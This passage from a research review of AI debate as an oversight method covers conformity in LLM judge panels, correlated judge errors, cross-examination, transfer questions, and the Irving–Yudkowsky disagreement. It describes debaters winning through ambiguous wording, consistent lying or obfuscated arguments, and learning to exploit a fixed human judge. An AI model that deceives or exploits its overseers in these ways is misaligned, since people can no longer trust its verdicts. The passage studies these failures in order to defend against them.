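Carro and colleagues again assigned beliefs to the models, so that the majority's belief was true in half of the panels and false in the other half. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and those in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The models thus tended to follow the majority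 whether or not it was right.

In these panels of three, judges who were alone in holding the true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while judges who were alone in holding the false belief adopted the correct answer 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models, the pattern was reversed, with rates of 19% and 26%. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. Again, the assigned roles make it hard to tell whether a model really changed its mind.

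Mixed panels of seven lost three points while reading the debate and then gained six during discussion, so they ended only three points above where they started. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed panels different demographic characters to play, so the benefit could have come from the characters or from the different models. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any kind of panel.

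Other studies of language models as judges have found that their errors overlap heavily. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten juries of three strong judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges from the same Qwen3 model on one test, where 1 means they always made the same mistakes. Juries of models from different families also did worse than juries of independent judges would have.

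People probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but the experiments on debate have not shown by how much. A researcher could have 20 people judge each of 50 debates and measure how often they make the same mistakes. Training debaters to persuade a jury would be a harder test, because the debaters might look for beliefs that all the jurors share.

### Changes to the rules and instructions

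Barnes and Christiano proposed a rule called cross-examination after finding that debaters could win with ambiguous language. A debater may use a vague word early and decide what it meant only after seeing which meaning helps. Under cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the earlier point. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot tailor its answer to fit.

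In the debate on supersonic aircraft, for example, one side said that nobody could ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". The opponent could have asked a saved copy of that debater whether an airliner that sells tickets functionally exists. If the copy said yes, the debater could not later claim that Concorde didn't count without contradicting that answer. A judge can notice such a contradiction without knowing much about aircraft, so this is one of the few proposals that require less understanding from the judge rather than more.

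UK AISI points out that more recent human experiments, such as that of Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination. Experimenters can easily save a copy of a model, which they cannot do with a human debater's mind, so they could now test cross-examination with AI debaters and human judges by running the same debates with and without it. Even if it worked, it would not stop a debater who lied consistently from the start or help an honest debater find a flaw hidden in a long argument.

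Other changes take less effort. Developers can balance the speaking order, although there is little evidence that order affects human judges. A single critique may be enough for LLM judges, though perhaps not for human ones.

Irving and colleagues mention an instruction that is more promising and has stronger support than telling judges to look for physical evidence. Earlier research found that people can score higher on science tests when told to answer according to what is known instead of what they personally believe. Experimenters could give this instruction to a random half of the judges in a debate on a subject such as climate change, where many people know what scientists think but disagree with it.

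Transfer questions could help developers decide which verdicts to trust, though adding them would not by itself make a verdict more accurate. The theory suggests that these questions should test the step on which the verdict depended. For example, a judge can correctly reject a count of the primes below 32 because it includes 15, which is not prime, without knowing the right count. Asking that judge whether 21 is prime is therefore better than asking how many primes there are. A judge who gets the question about 21 wrong may have guessed about 15 or followed the more confident debater.

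Developers could write many such questions with known answers and use them to find the kinds of end point that judges get wrong. They could then send debates that reach those end points to different judges, or make the debaters continue to a simpler point. No experiment described here has tried this, so it is unclear whether judges who answer such questions correctly also give better verdicts.

### How far to rely on human judgement

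Researchers disagree about whether improvements like these can ever be enough. At a conference on AI alignment in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a written record of the event, Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

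If Yudkowsky is right, better debate rules will not be enough, because human institutions would also have to choose the judges, write the rules and notice when they fail. Irving's position leaves room for progress, but he told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods in use is certain to work on much more capable systems, and that AI development should already have slowed down.

Irving used the board game Go to explain why success with current systems may not last. A program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent and loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a former amateur player, said the same happened to him when he played too many weak opponents. A human judge is also an opponent of roughly fixed strength, so debaters trained against one could pick up similar bad habits.

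Irving hopes that researchers can find such failures in advance by proving what a procedure does under stated assumptions and by designing small experiments that contain the expected problem. For obfuscated arguments, an experimenter could give debaters a long chain of reasoning with one planted error and vary how hard the error is for them to find. The judge could check any step but would have time for only a few. If honest debaters won only when they could locate the error, the problem would be the difficulty of finding it. If they still lost after leading judges to the faulty step, the problem would be that judges didn't understand the error.
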